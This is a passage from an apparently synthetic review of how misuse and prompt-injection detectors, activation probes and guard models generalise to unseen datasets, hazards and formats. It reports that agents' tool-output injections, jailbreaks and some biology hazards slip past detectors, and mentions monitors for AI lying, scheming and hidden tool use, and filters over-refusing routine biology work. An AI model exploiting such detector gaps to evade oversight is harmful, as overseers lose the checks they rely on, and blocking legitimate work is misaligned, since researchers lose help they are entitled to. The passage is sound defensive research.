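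The way researchers collect abusive posts creates another shortcut. Abuse is rare in a random sample, so they often search where they expect to find it. If they search arguments about football, the word "football" appears more often in posts labeled abusive, and a classifier can use it as a cue. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that scores on popular datasets were much lower in realistic settings with less of this bias. The problem was most noticeable in datasets built by this kind of focused sampling, and it was worse in datasets with more *implicit* abuse, which is abuse without abusive words.

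That last result is bad news for misuse detection because harmful requests to an AI model often contain no insults, since a person who wants technical help has no reason to be rude. An insult such as "scum" signals abuse in an argument about football and in one about immigration, so a classifier that learns insults can apply what it learned to other topics. Without insults, the topic may be the easiest thing left to learn. In *Implicitly abusive language*, a later position paper, Wiegand reports that detecting implicit abuse still doesn't work well and partly blames the datasets.

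Misuse datasets share the collection problem. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic, so developers have people or models write them, usually one hazard at a time. A contractor who writes half of the harmful chemistry examples has the same effect as a prolific Twitter user. Developers can easily check for this by putting all of each author's examples in either the training set or the test set. If the score drops sharply compared with a random split, the detector was probably recognising authors.

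### Pivot features

In the example above, "scum" is a *pivot feature*, a cue that is common in both domains and goes with the same label in both. Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007) used pivots in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* to adapt classifiers that label product reviews as positive or negative. "Excellent" can serve as a pivot between book and blender reviews because it is praise in both, while "gripping" can't because it is praise only for a book.

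Their method starts with words, called pivots, that predict the label in the old domain and are frequent in both domains. It uses unlabelled reviews from both domains to train a small classifier for each pivot, which predicts from the other words whether the pivot is present. Suppose "gripping" predicts the pivot "excellent" in book reviews and "quiet" predicts it in blender reviews. The method then gives the two words similar positions on a new set of features, so a classifier trained on book reviews that gives "gripping" a positive weight will also give one to "quiet", without needing any labelled blender reviews. If the pivots change meaning between domains, however, the method will link the wrong words.

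It is hard to find equally good pivots for malicious planning. The markers in the general-marker hypothesis are the obvious candidates, but most of them change value from one hazard to another:

- *A named target* is alarming in a question about poisons. In cybersecurity, every administrator who asks for help names a machine, and honest customers with a question about fraud name their bank.
- *Concealment* is probably a good sign in fraud but a weaker one in cybersecurity, as the authorised penetration test shows.
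- *Acquiring materials* is routine in a chemistry laboratory.
- *A series of steps* describes most technical requests, including recipes.

A better candidate for a pivot is lack of consent, which means much the same whether the request concerns a computer, a bank account or a drink. But a pivot also has to be common, and people rarely write "without the owner's consent" in a request. A detector would usually have to infer the lack of consent from the request as a whole.

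False pivots can also arise from the way a dataset was written. Suppose one team writes the harmful examples for every hazard and tends to phrase them as blunt demands for detailed instructions, while the harmless examples come from real users. Bluntness is then common in every domain and always goes with the harmful label, so it meets the definition of a pivot. A detector that relied on it would do very well on an unseen hazard from the same team but would miss harmful requests that are phrased politely. Transfer between datasets is therefore much better evidence that a detector has learned more than surface cues when different people wrote the datasets.

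### Where the analogy breaks down

Fraud and spam filters get corrections from the people they protect. In *Adapted tree boosting for Transfer Learning*, many of the fraud labels come from chargebacks, in which a cardholder notices an unauthorised payment and reports it to the bank. The company in the study also buys fraud data from other firms and marks transactions that share a device or card with a known fraud. Someone who receives spam can report it with a button. But the victim of a harmful request to an AI model never sees the conversation, and the person who sent the request is unlikely to report it. The label is therefore usually someone's judgement of the text, and a detector can keep making the same mistake without anyone finding out.

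A developer who extends a misuse detector to chemistry may have no confirmed cases of misuse there, and so may be unable to use some of the remedies that worked best for spam and fraud. The strongest personal spam filters learned from the user's own corrections, and the fraud models trained on both countries needed confirmed cases from the new one. Even at a fraud rate of 0.21%, 60 million transactions contain about 126,000 frauds.

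Unlabelled traffic is easier to get. Lebichot and colleagues used it by treating every unlabelled transaction as genuine, because fraud is so rare. A developer could likewise label ordinary chemistry conversations as harmless, and nearly all of those labels would be right. But if all the harmful examples come from cybersecurity, chemistry vocabulary becomes a nearly perfect sign of harmlessness, and the detector may learn to let every chemistry request through. Something similar may partly explain why naive Bayes trained only on data from the old country beat the methods trained on data from both countries when labels were scarce.

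Fraud detectors also have the advantage of account history. A single purchase would be hard to judge without a record of the cardholder's habits, and a misuse detector often has only one conversation to work from. A provider that keeps earlier conversations could check whether a new one fits the user's habits, but a departure from habit is weaker evidence of misuse than of fraud because people use AI models to learn about new subjects. A biology student who starts asking about network security looks inconsistent but is probably taking another course.

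*Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) examines messages that one user considers spam and another wants to receive. Even an optimal filter does badly on them unless it takes account of who the user is. Misuse detectors have the same difficulty when a request is legitimate from an authorised user but misuse from an unauthorised one.

Misuse detectors also differ from these filters, partly to their advantage. The 2006 entrants had at most a few thousand labelled messages, with the words replaced by numbers, so their classifiers had no prior information about which words were synonyms. A guard model has already learned in pretraining that "gripping" and "quiet" can both be praise, so it would probably lose less accuracy in a similar move. But these studies also moved filters between more similar settings. Most spam is unwanted in any inbox, and card thieves in neighbouring countries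 do much the same things, whereas a request for help with a pathogen and a request for help with a fake invoice may have very little in common.

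## Tests on datasets the detector never saw

Developers usually test a detector by setting aside a random share of their examples before training. If the examples come from templates or from a few authors, the test examples look much like the training ones. The classifier in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) detects *prompt injections*, which are instructions that someone plants in material an AI model will read, such as an e-mail, to hijack the model. Its accuracy was 100.0% on a random tenth of the data, but 70.1% of those test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. On a test made up mostly of three attack types that were missing from the training data, its accuracy was 75.5%.

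### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Max Fomin applied a stricter test to a much larger collection in *When Benchmarks Lie*. He combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts are of four main kinds:

- *Direct harmful requests* ask openly for something harmful.
- *Jailbreaks* try to get past a model's safety training by the way they frame a request.
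- *Indirect injections* are prompt injections in e-mails, code, or the output of software tools.
- *Extraction attacks* try to make a model reveal hidden information, such as a password.

The two datasets of direct harmful requests contain 920 of the malicious prompts, under 2%. The overall results therefore mostly reflect attempts to manipulate a model rather than requests for dangerous help.

Fomin's detectors were activation probes that read a model's internal state at the end of the user's message. He tested them like this:

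1. Remove one dataset from the collection.
2. Train a new probe on all the others.
3. Score the probe on the dataset that was left out.
4. Put that dataset back and repeat with the next one.

The result for dataset i is

LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where Dᵢ is the dataset left out, f₋ᵢ is the probe trained on all the others, and M is a measure such as accuracy. LODO stands for "leave one dataset out". Fomin merged one tiny dataset with a close relative, so there were 17 rounds.

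For comparison, he ran ordinary cross-validation, which splits the whole collection into five random parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Every dataset then appears in both training and testing. The AUROCs, with all test prompts pooled, were:

| Model whose internal states the probe read | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
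| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The drop to an AUROC of 0.912 on Llama-3.1-8B means that the chance of a random harmless prompt scoring above a random malicious one rose 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%. The differences between models also didn't show up in cross-validation, where all four looked nearly perfect. Neither a larger model nor a more flexible classifier solved the problem. A probe on Llama-3.3-70B reached only 0.910, and a small neural network on the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.841.

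Even the lower figures may overstate performance, because a pooled AUROC mostly compares malicious prompts from one dataset with harmless prompts from another, and these often differ in format. Ranking prompts within a single dataset is harder. Across the six datasets that contain both classes, the AUROC within the left-out dataset ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. The lowest was for BIPIA, a set of e-mails, tables and code in which all but a few items contain an injection.

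### Large differences between similar datasets

AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct harmful requests. Tested on each dataset after training without it, Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench at a threshold of 0.5. It flagged 78.6% of one jailbreak dataset and 55.8% of the other. A detector's success rate on one set of harmful requests therefore poorly predicts its rate on another set of the same kind.

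These results depend partly on how the probe is built. Reading the internal state a few tokens later raised the HarmBench figure to 65.0%, but lowered the figure for a dataset of injections in e-mails from 71.4% to 29.1%. No choice of layer and token was best for every dataset. The results also depend on the model. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 98.9% of one dataset of injections in tool outputs, while probes on Qwen-3.5-2B flagged none of it.

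The false alarm rate also varied, with the probe flagging 0.4% of the harmless questions and instructions in the Dolly dataset but 17.4% of the harmless Enron e-mails. With Enron left out, nearly all the e-mails in the remaining dedicated e-mail datasets contain an attack, so the probe may have learned to treat the e-mail format as a warning sign. That would be the reverse of the suspected problem with the spam filter trained on Enron's mail.

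Six of the datasets have official test sets, which show what developers would have concluded from an ordinary test. On one dataset that mixes attacks with harmless prompts, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test set but 69.1% when the probe had never trained on that dataset. On another, the figures were 97.9% and 96.7%. This small gap could mean that the probe learned something general or that other datasets resembled this one. The two figures for each dataset come from somewhat different samples, so small differences mean little.

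### When the source gives away the label

Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless. A probe that can identify which of these eleven datasets a prompt comes from can label the prompt correctly without detecting anything malicious. For example, if every prompt in an all-malicious dataset contains the same greeting and no harmless prompt does, the greeting perfectly predicts that a training prompt is malicious.

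Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. A probe could therefore use a prompt's source as a shortcut, though it doesn't necessarily do so.

Single-class datasets aren't the whole explanation either, since datasets with both classes can also contain shortcuts. Among the datasets with both classes, excluding BIPIA because 95% of it is malicious, the average gap in accuracy between cross-validation and the leave-one-out test was still 12.5 points.

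### Counting the shortcuts

Fomin then looked for individual features that worked only because a particular dataset was in the training data. He used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that represents a model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The one for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, about 47 of which are active on an average token. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept that a person can recognise from examples.

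A classifier trained on these features gives each one a weight. The *retention* of feature j compares its weights with and without each dataset:

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

Here wⱼ is the feature's weight when the classifier trains on all the datasets, wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is missing, and the minimum corresponds to the dataset whose absence reduces the weight most. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier, which drops to 0.06 when one particular dataset is missing but stays near 2.0 when any other is. Its retention is 0.06/2.0 = 0.03. Fomin found a feature with this retention whose value depended on one mixed dataset. A negative retention means the feature switches from indicating harm to indicating harmlessness, or the reverse.

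Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama-3.1-8B, a cut-off of 0.3 gives 14% and one of 0.7 gives 56%.

Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B were at least 1.5 times as likely to be active on malicious prompts as on harmless ones. A developer who checked only which features correlate with malicious prompts would have considered these six sound.

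Removing the 14 shortcut features did not improve transfer. The average AUROC on left-out datasets with both classes went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin concludes that other features make up for the missing ones, and he does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The retention measure may also mislabel some features. If two features carry the same information, removing a dataset can shift weight from one to the other without making either less valid.

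The measure may still help people who review a detector's decisions. A feature's contribution to a prompt's score is its activity times its weight. Fomin multiplied this by the feature's retention so that features tied to a single dataset count for less. This changed the list of the 20 most influential features for 98% of prompts. He hasn't tested whether people find the new explanations more useful.

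### Seven attempted fixes

Fomin tried seven methods intended to make classifiers less dependent on the source of their data. The changes below are in the overall result of the leave-one-out test:

| Method | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training, with each dataset as a domain | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the internal states that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
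| Giving every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| A milder version of that reweighting | −0.5 |
| Giving every kind of attack the same weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless examples within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Deleting the 22 shortcut features (Gemma-3-27B only) | +0.7 |

None of them came close to closing the gap, although he didn't search every setting. The effects of domain-adversarial training varied widely across datasets, and no setting he tried both improved accuracy and gave stable results across runs.

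The second method is the most informative because it had a control, in which removing 16 random directions changed the result by only −0.02 points. The directions that identify the dataset must therefore also carry information about harm. Removing those directions raised accuracy on one dataset of injections by 21.4 points and lowered it on another by 34.4.

The proof by Zhao and colleagues about differing base rates gives a reason to expect this, since the share of malicious prompts is 0% in some datasets and 100% in others. Hiding a prompt's source therefore also hides much of what distinguishes the malicious prompts. A collection in which every source supplied both malicious and benign prompts would be a fairer test of the same methods.

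### Leaving out a whole kind of attack

When HarmBench is left out, AdvBench is still in the training data, and the internal states for the two are similar. Fomin therefore ran another test in which he left out every dataset in a category at once. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy changed as follows:

| Category left out | One dataset left out at a time | Whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
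| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The probe's detection rate for direct harmful requests fell below 50%, even though it still trained on thousands of jailbreaks, many of which presumably contain a harmful request inside an elaborate framing. A probe that had learned to recognise the request itself should have found it easier to detect without the framing, so this probe had probably learned more about the framing than the request.

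These categories are kinds of attack, not hazard domains. A request for a poison recipe and a request for a fake bank website both count as direct harmful requests, so the test doesn't measure whether a detector trained on one would recognise the other. Measuring that requires leaving a hazard topic out of the training data.

Leaving out even one dataset removes its format, authors, topics and type of attack from the training data together. A large drop in performance shows that the ordinary test overstated how well the detector works, but it doesn't show which of these changes caused the drop. The test also uses fixed prompts that nobody rewrote after seeing what the detector caught, as a determined attacker would, so a detector could pass and still be easy to evade.

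### Format and content

Liu (2026) partly separated format from content in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, which tested fifteen released prompt-injection detectors on BIPIA and on two benchmarks for AI agents, AgentDojo and τ-bench. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools, and the detectors check what those tools return.

The detector PIGuard did best on BIPIA, where it caught 95.1% of injections at a false-positive rate of 1%. On AgentDojo it caught 2.1% at the same false-positive rate. Across all fifteen detectors, the rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.01 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship).

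PIGuard's published training data include 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, though not the BIPIA attacks in Liu's test. They also include 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu used on τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack text it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing a new one, so training on the exact words did not improve detection in this unfamiliar kind of document.

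The best detector on both agent benchmarks caught 82.2% of the injections on one and 100.0% on the other. Liu found no overlap between its training data and the benchmarks, but the training data included documents and tool outputs with a similar structure. These results show that a detector can work on datasets it has never seen, but they also suggest that "never seen" is too broad a description. A new attack in a familiar format may be much easier to detect than an old attack in a new format.

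Format can also cause false alarms. PIGuard gave its highest score to a harmless tool output that confirmed a password update. Removing the field names from such outputs, leaving only the values, cut PIGuard's false-positive rate on one benchmark from 20.0% to 6.7% and hardly changed the share of injections it caught.

### Guard models and LLM judges

Fomin also compared his probe with detectors that read only the text. Two of them were Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, and an LLM judge based on Llama-3.1-8B. He set the probe's threshold to match each one's false-positive rate on harmless datasets, and the probe never trained on the dataset it was scoring. The true-positive rates were:

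| Kind of prompt | Llama Guard | Probe at the same false-positive rate (3.0%) | LLM judge | Probe at the same false-positive rate (4.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 97.4% | 63.9% | 85.8% | 67.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 55.6% | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Indirect injections | 27.4% | 60.4% | 7.1% | 64.9% |
| Extraction attacks | 15.2% | 54.1% | 31.8% | 63.4% |

The probe did better on most kinds of attack, but both of the other detectors easily beat it in the first row, which is the closest to misuse detection. Llama Guard did well on direct requests and badly on attempts to steal a password, as expected from its training on harmful content in conversations. A third detector, Meta's PromptGuard 2, had a false-positive rate of only 0.4%. At that rate it beat the probe on every kind of attack in the table except direct harmful requests.

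The results from Fomin's judge depended heavily on its prompt. Across four prompts, the judge caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, but at 93% it also flagged 18.9% of harmless inputs. Kramár and colleagues, however, found that the wording of their judge's prompt made little difference. The findings may differ because Fomin's judge was a small model and the task was unusual.

Developers rarely publish all their training data, so it is hard to tell how new any of these datasets are to a released guard model. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, reports that nine guard models were 6.5 to 57.2 points less accurate on newly written prompts than on public ones, but the new prompts were also meant to be harder.

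Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. Most of the seven are misbehaviour by the AI model, such as lying about a failed action, and only jailbreaks involve misuse by the user. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on conversations like those in the training data, one guard model caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the kinds it was trained on, an average of 38.8% across the excluded kinds, and 46.3% of jailbreaks.

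Feng and colleagues tested whether training on more kinds of failure produces a more general detector. For each kind of failure, they took six guard models, each trained on the basic data plus one of the other kinds, and counted every case that at least one of the six caught. They then trained a single guard model on all six other kinds together. If the single model caught more, it must have learned something from the combination that the separate models hadn't. It clearly did catch more for some kinds of failure, including scheming and hidden use of tools, but for most the results were similar. By analogy, a developer who adds one hazard after another to the training data can't count on the detector eventually generalising to hazards that are still missing.

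### Thresholds on unfamiliar data

Thresholds transferred badly too. The best threshold for Fomin's probe ranged from 0.01 on some left-out datasets to 0.73 on another. A developer without labels for a new dataset could not tell which threshold to use.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several detectors so that each would flag 5% of harmless prompts from the Dolly dataset, then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from real chatbot users. One detector, which compares a model's internal states on a prompt with stored examples, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the user prompts, depending on the model it monitored. A simple probe on one of the models flagged 19.8%.

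Real users' prompts are less tidy than a curated dataset and probably cover more subjects. Setting the threshold on real prompts instead of curated ones brought the false alarm rate closer to the target. This needs only harmless examples, which are easy to collect. But Tehabsim and colleagues found that, with the corrected thresholds, some detectors with a high AUROC missed most attacks of certain kinds.

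### Harmful images with text

Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, ran the same kind of test on memes, where a harmless picture and a harmless caption can be harmful together. They trained detectors on one of four datasets and tested them on the other three. The datasets differ in subject as well as source, so this is somewhat closer to a test across hazard domains.

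The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. Guessing gives a score of about 50. ProCap is a detector designed for hateful memes. The other detector is a general image-and-text model that Saha and colleagues fine-tuned on the labels.

| Training dataset | ProCap, same dataset | ProCap, average of other three | Fine-tuned model, same dataset | Fine-tuned model, average of other three |
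|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuPHI (generated images; hate, physical harm, pornography and fraud) | 89.6 | 41.8 | 91.6 | 59.6 |
| FHM (hateful memes) | 61.2 | 41.3 | 62.1 | 64.2 |
| Harm-C (memes about COVID-19) | 80.8 | 46.2 | 76.9 | 62.7 |
| Harm-P (political memes) | 88.1 | 55.3 | 64.2 | 62.6 |

When ProCap trained on the COVID-19 memes, its score fell from 80.8 on those memes to 49.8 on political memes and 47.3 on hateful ones, which is no better than guessing. The fine-tuned model transferred better from every dataset. When it trained on FHM, its average score on the other three datasets was no lower than its score on FHM itself. However, it scored only 62.1 on FHM, which left little room for a drop. MuPHI also raised the average, because the model scored 74.8 there and about 59 on each of the other two.

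Part of the drop may be joint error, which affects even a detector with no shortcuts, because the same image can have different labels in a dataset of hateful memes and a dataset of harmful political memes.

Saha and colleagues also tried rewarding a model for its reasoning as well as its answer. The reward was higher if the model identified the relevant evidence in the picture and the text and explained how the two combine. This improved all 27 transfer results for models trained on MuPHI, Harm-C or Harm-P, by an average of 2.5 points over fine-tuning on labels alone. For models trained on FHM, it made seven of nine transfer results worse. Saha and colleagues suggest that FHM's inconsistent labels may be the cause, since the method could have reinforced whatever the model learned from them.

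## Tests on hazards the detector never saw

The most direct test of transfer to a new hazard is to delete that hazard's examples from the training data, retrain the detector, and see whether it still catches them. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, did this with a small guard model that also marks the words behind its decisions. Their dataset, WildGuardMix, sorts unsafe prompts into risk topics. They picked four topics at random, removed all four from training, and compared the result with a model trained on everything. The F1 scores were:

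| Topic | Topic included in training | Topic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation campaigns | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Three scores barely changed. WildGuardMix assigns topics only to unsafe prompts, so each topic's test set may contain no safe ones. If so, an F1 of 62.2 means the model caught 45% of the copyright prompts, down from 77%, and none of the scores measures false alarms.

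Islam and Surdeanu conclude that their model doesn't rely on memorised topic words, but some of the topics they removed were closely related to topics that remained in the training data. When they removed disinformation campaigns, WildGuardMix's separate topic for material harm caused by misinformation remained. Cyberattacks and private information also remained, and both overlap with fraud. Copyright has no obviously related topic, so the vocabulary hypothesis predicts that detection would worsen most there. But the general-marker hypothesis predicts the same thing, since someone who wants the text of a novel doesn't need to deceive a victim or acquire materials.

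The paper's masking test also suggests that individual words matter a lot. Hiding the three words that the model had marked most confidently as unsafe lowered F1 from 87.1 to 77.0 on WildGuardMix and from 83.6 to 46.9 on another dataset, AEGIS2.0. The model's decisions often depend on very few words, though this doesn't make it a keyword filter, because it reads words in context.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), which is mainly about moving a probe from one language model to another, also tests held-out topics. On BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 harm categories, its probe detected harm almost perfectly in every category left out of training. A harder test used XSTest, whose safe prompts contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a Python process. With one of XSTest's eight categories left out at a time, the probe's AUROC was near 1 for most categories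 and fell to 0.78 for discrimination. The XSTest result is better evidence for general markers, because the harmless prompts were worded similarly to the harmful ones.

### What a shared dataset leaves in place

Removing a topic from the training data removes its vocabulary, but the detector can still learn the habits of the people or models that wrote the harmful prompts, the usual length of those prompts, and anything else that distinguishes them from the harmless ones. A detector that had learned only a surface cue, such as the bluntness of one team's harmful examples, would easily pass a test on the held-out topic. Success is therefore consistent with both transfer across hazards and reliance on surface cues. Failure is more informative, because the detector failed even though it could still use the shared style.

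Changing the dataset had a larger effect on Islam and Surdeanu's model than removing most of the topics did. The mid-sized version trained on WildGuardMix scored 82.1 on AEGIS2.0, compared with 86.6 for a version trained on AEGIS2.0 itself. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, it scored 55.3, compared with 68.7 for a version trained on ToxicChat. These are drops of 4.5 and 13.4 points, although the datasets also differ in topics and labelling rules. In Fomin's experiments, detectors also scored lower on datasets left out of training.

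McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained a probe to detect high-stakes conversations, meaning ones where the text suggests that significant harm could follow. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples in high-stakes and low-stakes pairs, on dozens of subjects from medicine to cybersecurity. The six test datasets came from other sources and included medical reports, social-media posts about mental health, and attempts to get harmful answers from a chatbot.

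The probe's mean AUROC on these datasets was 0.916. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best LLM judge or fine-tuned model. It did worst relative to the other detectors on the mental-health posts, and McKenzie and colleagues say they don't know why.

They also ran a words-only baseline, which most studies of transfer leave out. A classifier that only counts words labelled 88.9% of the training examples correctly, so word choice was enough to classify most of them. On the outside datasets, the best words-only classifier did far worse than the probe. The probe must therefore have used something that word counts miss, but it still sometimes relied on individual words. It flagged a harmless message about leaving through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it once the researchers deleted "emergency".

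This is encouraging, but a high-stakes conversation doesn't necessarily involve misuse. A frightened patient and a poisoner are both in high-stakes conversations, so a detector can transfer well on stakes without telling them apart. GPT-4o also labeled both the training and test data, and McKenzie and colleagues discarded the ambiguous cases, so real traffic will be harder to classify.

### Guard models in eight domains

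Developers who use a ready-made guard model usually don't know which hazards were in its training data, but they can still measure how evenly it performs across domains. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. They extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 official policies. For each rule, a language model with weak safeguards wrote examples that broke it, then harmless counterparts on the same topic.

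Some of the F1 scores are below. The test set is meant to be balanced, so a detector that flags everything would have an F1 of about 67.

| Guard model | Messaging | Finance | Law | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 61.2 | 49.6 | 44.2 | 13.8 | 81.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
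| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| LLM judge based on GPT-4o | 76.8 | 85.9 | 71.0 | 49.0 | 83.9 |

The Granite models did well on the formal language of finance, human resources and education, while the GPT-4o judge scored highest on social media. Performance was fairly consistent within a domain. Llama Guard 4, for example, scored between 62 and 66 on messaging, online communities and streaming. Kang and colleagues call this pattern domain specialisation and suggest that the Granite models' training concentrated on regulated business content, which is plausible but untested.

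Some of the variation comes from the domains rather than the guard models. All five models in the table did worst on code generation, which includes insecure programming and biased implementations that may not count as harmful under a guard model's own policy. Llama Guard 3's drop from 81.6 on cybersecurity to 13.8 on code could therefore come from a disagreement about labels (joint error, in learning theory), which retraining on better features wouldn't fix.

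A high catch rate can also overstate how well a detector transfers. Llama Guard 2 caught 86.6% of the harmful legal examples, but its F1 there was 62.2, which implies that more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

### Specialist biology

Biology is a harsher test because legitimate researchers use alarming vocabulary every day. For *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), 14 experts wrote 107 tasks for AI agents. Sixty-one are routine analyses adapted from published research, often containing words that might trigger a filter. The other 46 are fictional hazardous tasks whose text looks ordinary, so recognising the danger requires analysing the attached data. The lead authors work at the companies American Wetware and LatchBio, and the agents ran on LatchBio's platform. Companies that build AI tools for biologists presumably want fewer refusals of legitimate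 work, which may have influenced the conclusions.

The tests covered 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous tasks. Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model had done any work. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model itself declined only 4%.

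Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusals follow the surface language of a request, and the false alarms support this. The missed hazards are weaker evidence, since a filter that reads only the request can't recognise a danger the request doesn't mention. The benchmark deliberately makes vocabulary a misleading guide to harm, so even a filter that relies moderately on words will perform badly. Wintermute and colleagues also cite a correlation of 0.91 between the refusal rates on the two kinds of task, but that could arise because some providers set stricter thresholds than others. The routine tasks also aren't meant to be perfectly safe, so a cautious provider might refuse some of them on purpose.

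These results describe whole systems, so they don't isolate the detector. LatchBio's follow-up, *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, addressed this by running six openly available guard models on 73 of the tasks, with the attached data pasted into the prompt. Youden's J is a useful summary here. It is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, and it is 0 for a detector that flags at random. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses it to measure how well models' refusals separate biological prompts of different risk levels, because a model can get a high refusal rate by refusing everything.

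| Guard model | Hazardous tasks flagged | Routine tasks flagged | J, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% | 21 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% | −3 |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% | −3 |
| Shieldstral, strictest threshold | 24% | over 50% | below −26 |

Llama Guard 4 looks best, but with only 33 hazardous and 40 routine tasks, even its 21-point difference could be chance. Its category for weapons of mass destruction triggered 34 times on routine research and 3 times on hazardous tasks. Most of its catches came under a category for code interpreter abuse. LatchBio suspects the model was reacting to scripts and data files, which seems the most likely explanation. If so, a surface cue produced many of its correct answers as well as its false alarms.

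The routine tasks that the guard models flagged most often nearly all named a well-known disease. WildGuard also sometimes responded to long biological sequences with repetitive nonsense instead of a verdict. Some of the failures therefore come from unfamiliar input formats and have little to do with how the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Describing the new hazard in words

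A guard model that reads a written policy might not need training examples for each new hazard. It receives a description of what to flag along with each request, so a developer could cover a new hazard by writing a paragraph about it.

LatchBio gave two of the guard models in its test, gpt-oss-safeguard and Mistral's Shieldstral, a biosecurity policy that exempted general, educational and defensive work that gives no meaningful help towards a weapon. The policy made little difference. Shieldstral's AUROC was 0.41, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, though 73 tasks are too few to distinguish the two.

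The written reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard suggests what went wrong. It cited the policy in 72–82% of runs, so the model was addressing the right question. But on hazardous tasks, it concluded that the request was legitimate 84% of the time. A policy can define what counts as harmful, but it doesn't give the model the expertise to recognise a dangerous construct in a data file.

Policies may work better when they concern ordinary conduct. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a small guard model on policies that were missing from its training data. Its F1 was 60.5 points higher than that of a Qwen3Guard model of the same size on one benchmark, and 18.3 points higher on another. The comparison somewhat favours the small model, because Qwen3Guard comes with its own nine categories. In the same tests, PolicyGuard did well on a policy benchmark but failed on logs of AI agents' actions, while a guard model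 specialised in agents did well on the logs and less well with policies. Evidently, a detector can follow a new policy and still be unable to handle a new format.

Someone also has to notice that a new policy is needed. *ProGuard* (2025) tests whether guard models can do this by deleting half of the categories from a model's list and asking it whether unsafe content belongs to a remaining category or to none of them. Most models struggled with this task. A guard model may correctly flag a new kind of harm but assign it to an existing category, as Llama Guard 4 apparently did with biology, so the developer won't learn that the hazard is new.

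### Training a small classifier for the new hazard

If a description isn't enough, a developer can collect labelled examples and train only a small part of the detector. Li, Yi and colleagues (*SingGuard-NSFA*, 2026) built a guard model for threats to AI agents, such as password theft or tool misuse. They then froze it and trained a small classifier on its internal states to detect hate speech, violence, self-harm and other content outside its original scope. With this classifier, the largest version scored an F1 of 86.5 on users' requests, within a point of the best of the 13 models compared.

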